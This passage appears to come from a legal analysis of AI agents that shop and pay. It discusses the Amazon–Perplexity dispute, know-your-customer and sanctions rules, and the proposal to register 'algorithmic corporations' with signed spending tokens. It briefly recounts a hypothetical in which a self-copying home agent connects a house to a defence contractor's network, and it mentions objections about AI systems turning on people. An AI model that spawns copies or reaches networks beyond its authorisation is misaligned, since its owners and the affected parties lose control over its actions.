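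Courts have decided very little about purchases by AI agents. In the best-known dispute, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop through a customer's Amazon account. A federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, reasoning that the agent had the customer's permission but probably not Amazon's. An appeals court then suspended the order. The case concerns access to a website, so it doesn't settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

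### When the customer is only an address

Banks, exchanges and many custody companies have to identify their customers. An American bank's procedures must give it a reasonable belief that it knows each customer's true identity. Ordinary sellers generally don't have to identify their customers, so the publisher can sell a price file to an address without asking for a name.

It also mostly concerns a company's own customers. The custody company has to know the importer, but it may know little about the publisher. The "travel rule" requires regulated companies to send names with transfers between them. The US threshold is $3,000, a thousand times the price of the coffee file. The EU rule has no minimum for transfers between crypto companies. If a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a wallet it claims to own, the company must check that the customer controls the wallet.

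A facilitator is harder to classify. It submits payments but never holds the money, which is a good argument against treating it as a money transmitter. That argument is much weaker for a facilitator that also keeps customers' keys or balances.

Sanctions apply far more widely, and prohibit an American seller from dealing with anyone whose property the US government has blocked, however small the sale. Civil liability doesn't require knowledge, so the publisher could be liable even if its agent hadn't identified the buyer. The government considers the seller's precautions when it decides on a penalty.

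The US Treasury's sanctions list includes some cryptocurrency addresses, and software can check a payer's address against the list before the publisher releases a file. A match is strong grounds for refusing the sale, but the absence of one proves little because a sanctioned person can create a new address in a second. A company is also blocked if sanctioned people own at least half of it, even if neither its name nor its address is on the list.

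Clustering can extend the search to addresses that seem connected to a listed one, but a false link would lead the seller to turn away an honest customer. Exact matching with occasional closer checks seems reasonable for someone selling three-dollar files, while a seller of software with military uses should ask for the customer's name.

Sanctions law also has trouble with addresses that nobody controls. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a mixer on Ethereum, in 2022. A federal appeals court held in November 2024 that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts weren't anyone's property, so the Treasury had exceeded its powers by blocking them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. An agent whose key exists only inside a TEE usually differs from those contracts because someone can still update it, turn it off or withdraw its money, which gives the authorities someone to pursue.

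### Companies identified by their keys

All these rules depend on identifying a person or company behind the software. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that this will become harder when swarms of agents copy themselves, hire other agents and disappear. They imagine a home-network agent that starts 17 copies of itself and consults several other models. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of the agents, nobody can tell which, connected the house to a defence contractor's network.

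One proposal for assigning legal responsibility distinguishes two tasks. "Thin" identification links an agent's action to a human principal. "Thick" identification separates the agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can give each unit a reason to behave well. The proposed solution to both is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

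If the importer used an A-corp for its purchases, the arrangement would work roughly as follows:

1. The importer registers the A-corp and discloses the human owners. The registry assigns the A-corp a number and records its public key.
2. A managing AI system receives the master key, which can commit the A-corp to anything the law permits.
3. The manager issues the purchasing agent a token, a limited credential that allows it to spend up to $20 a day on coffee prices until 31 December.
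4. The agent presents the token to the publisher, whose software checks the signature and the limits against the registry.
5. If the agent orders cocoa prices, the check fails and the publisher refuses the sale.

The publisher wouldn't need to know how many AI systems are involved or whether today's agent is the same as yesterday's. Every action under a valid token would belong to the A-corp, which couldn't later claim that a subordinate agent had exceeded its authority. Arbel and colleagues expect that some sellers won't demand credentials voluntarily because they prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They therefore want the law eventually to require A-corps for significant public-facing actions by AI agents, and to require businesses to check them.

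A shared key causes few problems for thin identification. If the purchasing agent and the former engineer use the same token, the publisher can still hold the A-corp to the order. This resembles Article 4A but appears stricter, because the proposal lacks Article 4A's exception for a customer who proves that the breach came from elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues accept a harsh rule because it gives every A-corp a strong incentive to guard its keys, but that incentive does not help an owner whose key was stolen despite reasonable care.

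Rented keys are a more serious test. Suppose the reseller that the publisher banned pays an A-corp to use its token. The registry confirms the token because it is genuine. The A-corp answers for whatever the reseller does, which should make an A-corp with valuable assets reluctant to rent out its key. But the publisher still doesn't know that it is selling to the reseller. Arbel and colleagues propose penalties for fraudulent credentials, but legislators would have to decide whether lending a genuine one counts. They also say they will answer the objection that criminals could switch identities, but they go on to answer different objections, about whether AI systems have real goals, whether AI systems might turn on people later, and whether A-corps would take over too much of the economy.

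An A-corp with almost no money has little to lose by renting out its key. If a fraudster forms 100 A-corps with $50 each, and each buys a $600 subscription on credit and doesn't pay, the publishers are owed $60,000 but the A-corps hold only $5,000. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which an owner normally loses no more than their stake in the company.

Their main reply is that courts can already "pierce the veil" and make owners pay personally if a company has too little capital, if owners mix its money with their own, or if it serves as a cover for fraud. They want courts to do this readily for A-corps, and would accept unlimited liability if experience shows it is needed. They also expect sellers in high-stakes deals to check how much money an A-corp has, and they expect registration and capital costs to discourage people from forming A-corps by the hundred.

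These replies work better for a large loss than for many small ones. A publisher owed $600 may spend more than that persuading a court to pierce the corporate veil, and the named owner may be a nominee with no money. Market pressure helps only those who can choose whom they deal with. Arbel and colleagues concede this limit for accidents, whose victims never agreed to deal with the A-corp.

Undercapitalisation also weakens their solution to thick identification. They argue that AI systems need money and computing power to achieve their goals, so the threat of losing an A-corp's assets will make the systems that run it careful, and badly run A-corps will go out of business. But an A-corp created to commit one fraud and then fail has no reason to be careful. A minimum deposit or compulsory insurance would give victims something to claim, but a $10,000 deposit would make little sense for an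 importer that wants its agent to spend $20 a day.
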